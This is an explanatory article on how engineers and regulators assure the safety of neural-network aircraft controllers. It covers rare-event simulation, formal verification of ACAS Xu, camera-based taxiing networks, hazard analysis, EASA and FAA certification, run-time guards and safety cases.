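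But the trials would have to resemble real emergencies. If all 3,000 took place in calm air with working sensors, they would reveal little about a landing in ice with a failing airspeed probe. Tests of neural networks have the same limitation. Valentin and colleagues point out that assurance of a network often rests on its score on images held back from training. Even if a landing network made no serious mistake on 1,261 such images, its true error rate could be as high as one in 420, and that bound would apply only to images of the same kind.

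### Simulating the rare cases

Simulators are faster than real flight, and many can run at once. A thousand processors, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would cover three billion hours in about four months. Most of that time would go on uneventful flights, so engineers usually make the dangerous events more common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. If an event sequence x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulator, the estimate from N runs is

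P(crash) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum covers only the runs that end in a crash.

Suppose that the cargo aeroplane's left engine fails just after one take-off in 100,000, and that a strong gust follows within seconds in one of every 1,000 such failures. The controller can handle either event alone, but it crashes in a tenth of the cases where both occur. The true risk is then

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ per take-off

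An ordinary simulation would produce one crash in a billion take-offs. If the engineers instead start every run with both the failure and the gust, 1,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Weighting each crash by 10⁻⁸, the probability that the failure and the gust occur together, again gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹ per take-off, with a sampling error of about 10 per cent.

That error does not account for events the engineers left out. If the engine also drops to partial power on one take-off in 100,000, and the controller crashes in a tenth of those cases, the real risk is a thousand times the estimate. More runs would reduce the calculated error without correcting the estimate. The estimate also depends on the probabilities assigned to the listed events. If strong gusts are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the risk from this combination is ten times as high.

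A related method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. They searched for sequences of small image disturbances that led to a failure, and found more probable sequences than simpler searches did. Designers can fix the failures found this way, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Valentin and colleagues note that this kind of black-box failure analysis was an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu.

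### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

A formal proof covers every case in a model, including those that tests might miss. Researchers have tried this on ACAS Xu more than on any other aircraft neural network. ACAS Xu chooses its advice from very large tables, which engineers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks in an early prototype. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network is used. That network then scores five options: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

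Researchers usually check these networks against ten properties first published in 2017. One is that the network must command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. To prove this, a program must verify that no combination of inputs in the stated range leads to "do nothing".

The difficulty comes from the neurons. Each one outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two cases. With 300 neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Verification programs therefore calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once, and split the range when the limits are too loose. A network with two neurons shows how:

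a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, and the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output can reach 1, so the simplest limit on y is 2, which is too high to prove the property. The engineers can prove it with a single split of the range at zero. When x is negative, a is zero, and when x is positive, b is zero, so y is at most 1 in both cases.

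Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

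Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On a set of image classifiers chosen to be hard, the best program settled 38 of 60 queries. Verification programs also have bugs. Eight of the 13 entrants, including the overall winner, returned at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main part of the competition. The organisers would eventually like every program to output a proof that others can check, so that engineers would have to trust only a small checker. Many of the programs also analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but real computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network.

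*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. These limits are more informative than a single counterexample, but calculating them requires an assumption about how often each input occurs. Also in 2026, Boniol and colleagues compressed the original tables into decision diagrams instead of using networks. The diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables and are much easier to check.

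### The network and the aircraft together

Proving all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions, because a network may correctly command a turn now and reverse it three seconds later. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft to find out what happens over a whole encounter.

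They made the problem easy for the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every command at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They also rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that each cell of the grid had one definite answer. The analysis then worked backwards:

1. It divided all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (150 metres) of each other at the same height, into 1.27 million groups.
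2. For each group, it calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It ran the networks on those earlier states and kept the ones where the network would have given the command that led to the near-collision.
4. It repeated this until no earlier states remained, which proved the group impossible, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, beyond the system's range. In that case, it had found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

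The analysis usually found such a path in less than a minute. The aircraft also came too close when Bak and Tran replayed these cases on the original networks, without rounding. In one case, a fast intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was moving clear of its path, and the system turned the aircraft back into that path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision. The intruder was then crossing directly behind the aircraft, where the measured angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is probably the cause.

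Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 metres per second). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and just below this range, at 964 feet per second, the original system was unsafe again. The proof also applies only to the rounded system and checks for collisions only once a second. Bak and Tran suggest that an aircraft could use the rounded version in flight, since a small loss in performance might be acceptable for a system that engineers can check completely.

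These results also show how much random testing can miss. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the two aircraft were converging in height. On average, only about seven in every 100 batches of 1.5 million contained an unsafe path. All of those paths occurred at speeds of 343 feet per second or less, far below the case at 964 feet per second. Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. This can also hide unsafe cases, because a system can reduce the total while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

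Bak and Tran's findings concern an early network prototype. They do not show that the ACAS Xu tables themselves are unsafe.

### What is a correct answer to a photograph?

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because the inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can define "straight ahead" as a range of angles. The contents of a camera image can't be defined this way, as Boeing's experimental taxiing system shows. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. An ordinary controller then uses these numbers to steer.

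Boeing had a clear requirement for the whole system, which was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). Researchers at Berkeley tested this in 30-second flight simulator runs. But a proof about the network needs a rule such as "for every picture taken two metres left of the line, the answer must be close to two metres", and nobody can state which arrays of pixels are pictures taken two metres left of the line. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, describe this missing link between an aircraft's position and its camera image as a central challenge for proofs about camera-based landing.

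Researchers often prove a weaker property instead. They take one image x₀ and show that small changes to its pixels cannot change the answer much:

if every pixel changes by at most ε, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

This is useful, but the network could be wrong about x₀ and equally wrong about everything near it. A shadow or wet patch also changes some pixels by far more than ε.

Another approach is to replace the camera with a model. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a second network to generate the camera's image from the aircraft's position and heading. The combined network takes a few numbers as input instead of an image, so ordinary verification programs can analyse it. In the 2026 competition, nine programs settled all 60 queries about a taxiing network with only four inputs, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle for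 a network of this size.

The model may not draw what a real camera would see. The 2021 approach varies the images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of those numbers does not cover any clear range of weather or light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting. In both taxiing and emergency-braking tasks, its model matched unseen images better than the earlier models did, with as few as 1/130 as many parameters.

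They then used their methods to check the braking system. With the older image model, they could decide for every starting state whether the system was safe, whereas the best previous program had left 38 per cent of them undecided. With their own model and colour images, they decided more than 80 per cent. They acknowledge that these guarantees hold for the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful. For example, if the model varies the light but never generates snow, a proof for every level of light does not cover a snowy taxiway.

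### Looking for unsafe interactions

Someone has to decide what to include in a simulator or a proof. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for making that selection more complete, preferably before anyone designs the system. Analysts start with commands, rather than with parts that break as in traditional analysis, and look for ways each command could be unsafe even if every part works.

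Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied it to the formation flight test mentioned earlier, in which a guard and a safety pilot would watch over a learned controller on the second aircraft, the wingman. The analysis had four stages:

1. They listed five unacceptable losses, such as death or injury, damage to the aircraft and entry into prohibited airspace.
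2. They listed six hazards that could lead to these losses, including flying too close to another aircraft, losing control and manoeuvring too violently.
3. They drew a diagram of every person and component, with the commands and information that pass between them.
4. For each signal, they asked whether it could be unsafe if someone or something sent it in the wrong situation, failed to send it, sent it too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. They then looked for ways this could happen and wrote requirements to prevent them.

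Some of the results would be hard to find by asking which part might break:

| Unsafe interaction | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The guard sends its correction too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The guard must finish within part of the slot |
| The switch passes on a wrong speed | The guard sends feet per second and the switch expects knots | Both must use the same units and format |
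| The guard cannot restore a safe distance | Someone turned it off, then on again when the aircraft were already too close | The controls must check the distance and warn the crew first |
| The safety pilot gives an unsafe command | The learned controller stayed within its limits but still wore the pilot out | The pilot must end the test early if impairment seems likely |

The analysis also led the team to add several signals to the design that keep the crew informed about the network and the guard. The team also added a check that a newly entered geofence is not too close for the aircraft to stay inside it.

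STPA's questions about timing might have led an analyst to the flaw behind Qantas flight 72, though the analyst would still have had to think of the second spike. The method does not estimate how likely each problem is, and its results are only as complete as the diagram.

The wingman study assumes that the pilots or the ground crew will notice any event outside the list, take control and end the test. Many of its requirements also have the crew follow a contingency plan, and the study acknowledges that writing those plans is a substantial task in itself. A pilotless cargo aircraft would need the plans in software, along with some way to detect when none of them fits.

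### Which method would catch a weak engine?

When the cargo aeroplane's left engine drops to 40 per cent power, the controller makes a mistake that all these methods could miss. Test flights would expose it only if the fault happened to occur or someone thought to stage it. A simulation aimed at rare failures would leave out this fault because partial power is not on the list of events. A proof could cover every speed, height and wind in the model, but only for an engine that is either working or failed.

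Hazard analysis has the best chance of identifying a partial loss of engine power. An analyst who follows the throttle command to the engine has to ask what could stop the engine from producing the commanded thrust, and partial power loss is a natural answer. Engineers can then add it to the simulator and to the model used in the proof. It therefore makes sense to do the hazard analysis first and revisit it whenever a test or a failed proof reveals something unexpected.

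The airliner near Sioux City is a harder case. An analyst might well have put unresponsive control surfaces on the list without imagining that engine fragments could cut every hydraulic line. But to test or prove a response, engineers would also have needed a model of how the aircraft flies without working control surfaces. None of these methods covers an event that is missing from both the list and the model, and further testing of the listed events does not reduce the risk from the missing one.

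## How is the safety argument made to a regulator?

A manufacturer has to turn its hazard analysis, tests and proofs into an argument that a regulator will accept. The industry settled the form of this argument for conventional software decades ago, but regulators and manufacturers are still working it out for learned components.

### From a hazard to tested code

Three industry standards set out the steps. ARP4761A covers hazard assessment, ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, and DO-178C covers software. For the cargo aeroplane that loses its left engine after take-off, the work might go like this:

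1. Analysts ask what would happen if the controller responded wrongly. The aeroplane would crash, so they class the failure as catastrophic.
2. Engineers give the software a matching design assurance level, in this case A.
3. They write detailed requirements. One might be that if the left engine's torque stays below 20 per cent of the commanded value for 0.1 seconds, the software must apply right rudder within another 0.1 seconds.
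4. Programmers write the code and record which requirement each part of it serves.
5. Testers derive tests from the requirements, run them and measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

The design assurance level sets how rigorously the developers must work. It is not a permitted failure rate.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome on its own |
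| B | Hazardous | Each decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | Each statement in the code |
| D | Minor | No measurement of the code required |
| E | None | DO-178C sets no requirements |

Suppose the code applies rudder if the torque is low and the aircraft is airborne. Level C requires one test, in which both conditions are true and the rudder command runs. Level B requires a second test, in which the command does not run. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the torque condition false, and one with only the airborne condition false.

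Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explains why testers measure which code the tests run as well as checking the results. The tests show that the software does what it is required to do, and the measurement gives confidence that it does nothing else. If tests for every requirement leave some code unused, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

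This process is good at finding code without a requirement, but it can miss a requirement that nobody wrote. The example software would pass every test at level A, even though it does nothing if the left engine drops to 40 per cent power, because its threshold is 20 per cent.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* where the process fails for a neural network. Engineers can write a general requirement, such as finding the runway in a daylight image, but they cannot break it into detailed requirements for the network's internal numbers. This is because training sets those numbers, and nobody can say which requirement a particular one serves.

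Measuring code coverage doesn't help either. A typical network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage and still give the tester almost no information about how the network will handle the next image.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, finds the same break between the requirements and the learned algorithm. The usual methods still work once the network is trained, and engineers can verify that the aircraft's computer runs it correctly. The FAA also expects traditional failure analysis to be difficult, since engineers may be unable to identify how a network could go wrong.

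A manufacturer can support its safety argument by collecting evidence about the network's training, putting a trusted safeguard around the network, flying only where a crash would do little harm, or combining these approaches.

### Learning assurance

EASA's name for evidence about the training is learning assurance. It means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements and copes with inputs it has not seen. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the manufacturer has to show that:

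- its data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the operational domain
- it can trace each version of the network back to the data and training run that produced it
- the network's performance on new inputs stays within a calculated limit
- noise, small changes and adverse conditions do not upset the network
- converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.

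The calculated limit is called a generalisation bound. A standard one, for a network tested on n images that it never saw in training, is

error rate in service ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 images and δ at 5 per cent, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. The bound also assumes that the images in service come from the same mix of conditions as the test images, and an unanticipated event can break that assumption however large n is.

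EASA relies heavily on the operational domain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, reports that the agency treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't show which rule produced an output, so they show that the system produced it under conditions for which they have evidence. This argument works only if the description of the domain includes every condition that matters. If the domain is "daylight, dry runway, visibility above five kilometres", a half-repainted runway falls within it, even if no training image shows one.

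*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define the domain and trace it through to the network. This is a serious gap because much of the safety argument depends on the domain.

### What Europe's proposed rules cover

EASA sorts uses of AI by how much authority people hand over. EASA (2026) set out the levels in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific:

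| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Does not deal with it directly |
| 1 | Helps someone gather information or make a decision | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Makes some decisions and carries them out | Oversees it and can override it |
| 3 | Operates automatically | Has little or no part during the operation |

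An aircraft that flies itself under a remote pilot's close supervision might fit level 2, while one that flies without such supervision is at level 3.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on the subject, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They cover only levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal is not yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is expected to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

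The NPA responds to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, quotes a passage from the Act that calls for analysis of "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". This covers a partial loss of engine power, but not an event that nobody could have described.

A separate document, Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, covers Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, the method behind many learned flight controllers. EASA (2026) released it in June for comment until 12 August. The paper is not binding, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has applied objectives from earlier issues to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design.

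The Concept Paper addresses unforeseen events more directly than the AI Act passage does. According to the blog post, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to bound the uncertainty instead. Where no person is monitoring the system, an independent "operational oversight system" could do so, much as a run-time guard does. In its paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA also suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how they will detect unexpected behaviour in service.

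Learning assurance alone cannot currently get a learned controller with full authority over an aircraft approved in Europe. EASA has said it will initially accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if they were trained on labelled examples before the flight. A controller whose errors could destroy the aircraft would normally be at level A. According to the blog post, the proposed Issue 3 would let EASA lower the required level by one step for a system that makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure would be catastrophic.

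### The joint standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies behind ARP4754B and its European equivalent, have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Its draft standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, explains that the first issue covers only networks that learned from labelled examples and do not change in service. Manufacturers must still do a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for a level above C. A later issue is meant to cover reinforcement learning.

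Agreement has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE has listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA and the FAA also want different things from the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries mainly about the timetable, because it needs the standard to support its rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network, and would rather evaluate the finished product. It wants measurements such as expected error, confidence in each output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the range of valid inputs.

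The FAA's objection is partly convincing, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But measurements of the finished network depend on the choice of test data, so the FAA would also need evidence about that choice.

The FAA has agreed to a method of compliance for one small neural network, which Collins built to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins first gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational domain, an account of the data and training, and test results. The two then agreed on the method and recorded it in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle how a novel design can meet the rules. The function is at level D because it only advises a pilot who remains in charge. The case shows that the FAA can approve a method for a learned component, but it is little evidence of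 how the FAA would treat one that flies the aircraft.

### Putting the burden on a guard

A manufacturer can argue that a neural network's unintended behaviour cannot endanger the aircraft, instead of proving that the network has none. This argument underlies run-time assurance and the ASTM standard for it, F3269. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a network steered an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The engineers deliberately trained one version on morning images only and ran it at four in the afternoon. Conventional monitors, using satellite navigation, ordinary image processing and motion sensors, slowed or stopped the aircraft before it strayed too far, but an aeroplane in flight cannot stop and would need a different backup.

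Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can when the monitor checks for a minimum height. This is harder for a camera-based landing, because the monitor needs another way to locate the runway.

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, checked the argument against a real set of rules, the US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. Their design was a neural network whose commands pass through a safety filter of the barrier-function kind. The handbook assumes that

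controller verified ∧ aircraft verified ⇒ aircraft safe

where ∧ means "and". With a filter, the reasoning becomes

simpler controller properties verified ∧ filter verified ∧ simpler aircraft properties verified ⇒ aircraft safe

The handbook does not provide for the filter, so the researchers reviewed the relevant criteria in section 14, on system safety, and section 15, on computer systems. They checked whether the handbook's usual verification method was practicable for a complex network under each criterion. It was practicable for all but two criteria, and for those two they wrote an argument based on the filter.

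| Part of the handbook | What it asks | Did the filter argument fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 14.3.3 | Evaluate whether the software could contribute to hazards | Partly: only for hazards that the filter's limits prevent |
| Criterion 15.2.3 | Plan how to verify every function of the integrated system | Yes, with no limitation noted |
| Sections 4 and 6 | Criteria on systems and control behaviour | Not analysed, for lack of time |

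Because the fit is only partial, the manufacturer would need another limit or argument for each hazard the filter does not cover. For example, a filter that enforces a minimum height and a geofence would not stop a network from overheating an engine or draining a battery. The missing sections on control behaviour also matter, because that is where a learned controller differs most from an ordinary one.

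The safety argument depends on the filter checking every command, so the manufacturer must show that it derived each barrier function correctly, that the filter can satisfy all of them at once, and that the filter computes an answer in time. The paper gives a total of 51 pieces of evidence, but its breakdown by type adds up to 55. Eleven are proofs or other mathematical analysis, and most of the rest are reviews, models and simulations.

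Rowanhill and colleagues define a safe command as one that keeps the aircraft within its limits if the aircraft carries it out correctly. A damaged aircraft might not do so, so the safety argument could fail even if the filter and the proof have no faults.

The study was an exercise on an abstract design, and no authority has approved an aircraft based on it. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA was still asking basic questions about run-time assurance: how anyone can be sure that the monitor's model is right, how confident they can be in the backup, and why the backup should not fly the aircraft all the time if it is guaranteed to be safe. The last question is easy to answer, because a backup that can only turn back or pull up cannot deliver cargo, but the first two are harder.

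A guard may also help European manufacturers less than they hope. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a learned component's assurance level to be reduced simply because the component is part of a larger system. To justify any reduction, a manufacturer would have to show that the guard is independent.

### Approval by where the aircraft flies

A regulator can also accept a less certain controller if a crash would harm few people. For an aircraft with nobody aboard,

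expected deaths per hour = crashes per hour × people in the area the crash would hit

if everyone in that area dies. Suppose that a crashing cargo drone sweeps 1,000 square metres, and that it crashes once in 10,000 hours.

| Place | People per square kilometre | Expected deaths per crash | Expected deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 2 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Suburb | 2,000 | 2 | 200 |

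Moving the route reduces the risk a thousandfold without changing the software. European regulators use a similar method for many drones, the specific operations risk assessment developed by JARUS. It combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk of hitting other aircraft, and the result determines how much evidence the operator must supply.

The FAA calls the same principle the safety continuum. It considers that level D may be enough for a system that could cause a loss of control on a small uncrewed aircraft, while the same fault on an airliner would require level A. In its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), the agency plans to concentrate its resources on complex and higher-risk operations.

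This approach depends less than the other two on a list of possible causes of failure, because the number of people below a drone is the same whether ice, a coding error or something nobody has imagined causes the crash. But the calculation holds only while the drone stays over the farmland. An unanticipated navigation fault could take it to the suburb, so the operator still needs a trusted way to end the flight.

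The approach is also of little use for an air taxi, whose passengers are aboard wherever it flies.

### The FAA in late 2026

The FAA has no general rule for learned components. In its roadmap, it prefers to apply existing regulations and settle new questions project by project, starting with functions that can do little harm. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Each new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance again. In 2024 the FAA thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It expected learning systems to remain a research topic for more than three years.

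*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed that their leaders would regularly review progress on certification and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

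Congress is considering two versions of a bill to speed up the certification of air taxis and similar aircraft. The Senate version, S. 3885, passed its committee on 22 July (Mondaq, 2026). A House committee approved the other, H.R. 7553, on 15 September. The House version would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan for improving its issue papers and standards, and 270 days to publish expected times for the main steps of certification (Ryan, 2026).

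The House bill also calls for uncrewed aircraft to have a level of safety "comparable" to that of crewed aircraft on similar missions, but it doesn't define the word or set a number. For a pilotless cargo aeroplane, it could mean the same limit on each failure condition, the same accident rate or the same risk to people on the ground. The bill has no provisions specific to AI, so it might speed up a regulator's decision on a learned controller without settling what that decision should be.

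### A short safety case

A safety case sets out the argument as claims, each with its evidence and assumptions. The example below is for the twin-engine cargo aeroplane, flown by a neural network with a filter that enforces a minimum height and a geofence. It adapts the structure used by Rowanhill and colleagues.

The main claim is that no command from the network will make the aeroplane hit the ground or leave its corridor while it is on its approved route. This is narrower than a claim that the aeroplane is safe.

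| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Where an unanticipated event could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The height limit and fence keep the aeroplane clear of the ground and of towns | Terrain survey, independent review | The map is current | Someone puts up a mast after the survey |
| 2. The filter always has a command that keeps the aeroplane within the limits | Proof, expert review, simulation of extreme cases | The aeroplane performs as the model predicts | An engine drops to 40 per cent power |
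| 3. Every command passes through the filter in time | Analysis of the design and of worst-case execution times, level A development | Engineers have found every source of delay | Two programs slow each other in a way nobody identified |
| 4. The filter has the correct position, height and speed | Independent sensors, tests with simulated faults | No single event misleads all the sensors | One electrical fault corrupts several of them |
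| 5. The aeroplane stays within its operational domain | Dispatch rules, monitors for wind and temperature | The listed conditions are the ones that matter | Insects block an air inlet in perfect weather |
| 6. After the filter has intervened, the aeroplane can land safely | Landing trials, stored landing sites | A usable site is within reach | Floodwater covers the nearest site |

The designers might have foreseen some of the events that could make the controller fail, and could then address those events with evidence. The safety argument relies on assumptions for all the events they did not foresee.

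When one engine is weak, the filter's model still uses full power, so with high ground ahead the filter acts too late and commands a climb that the aeroplane cannot achieve. The proof behind claim 2 is still correct, but it only covers an aeroplane with two good engines.

Once the assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask what checks it in flight. The designers could add the monitor described earlier, which compares the actual climb with the predicted one and gives the filter the lower figure. The monitor would have its own assumptions, such as that it detects the change early enough.

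### Does the argument find danger or hide it?

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and stop when the argument looks complete. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the fire risk, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

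A learned controller has no such record to make people complacent, but a completed table can have the same effect. Rowanhill and colleagues want outside experts to vet each argument, and its owners to update it whenever someone finds a flaw. A regulator could go further and pay a separate team to argue that the aircraft is unsafe. That would counter the bias, though the second team could also miss something.

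The other objection is that no safety case can count hazards its authors do not know about. Let p be the chance per hour of a crash when every assumption holds, and q the chance per hour that some assumption is false. Then

chance of a crash per hour ≤ p + q

Suppose proofs and tests show that the controller fails catastrophically once in a billion flight hours while their assumptions hold, but an assumption fails once in a million hours. The total rate of catastrophic failure could then be about a thousand times the airliner limit, and more proofs and tests under the same assumptions would not usefully reduce it. Nobody can calculate how often the assumptions will fail before the aircraft enters service, because the causes include events that nobody has anticipated.

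Defenders reply that a regulator doesn't need to know q if it limits how much harm can result. If the drone in the earlier table has a hidden flaw that causes an average of one crash every 10,000 hours, the expected number of deaths in its first 10,000 hours is 0.002 over farmland and two over the suburb. Starting over farmland therefore lets the operator discover the flaw with a thousandth of the expected deaths.

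Monitoring in service can reveal a false assumption before it causes a crash. If the designers expected the filter to intervene four times in 1,000 hours and it intervenes 40 times, something in their model is wrong and they can investigate. This works only if operators report such events and someone acts on them. The Qantas sensor unit, for example, had the same fault two years before the dive and went back into service.

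The reply is sound for the early stages, but it gets weaker each time the regulator relaxes a limit. After 10,000 hours without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as one in about 3,300 hours. If the regulator then allowed 10,000 hours over the suburb on that evidence alone, it would be accepting up to six expected deaths. Flying over the suburb would also expose the controller to cranes, radio interference and gusts between buildings, which the flights over farmland did not test.
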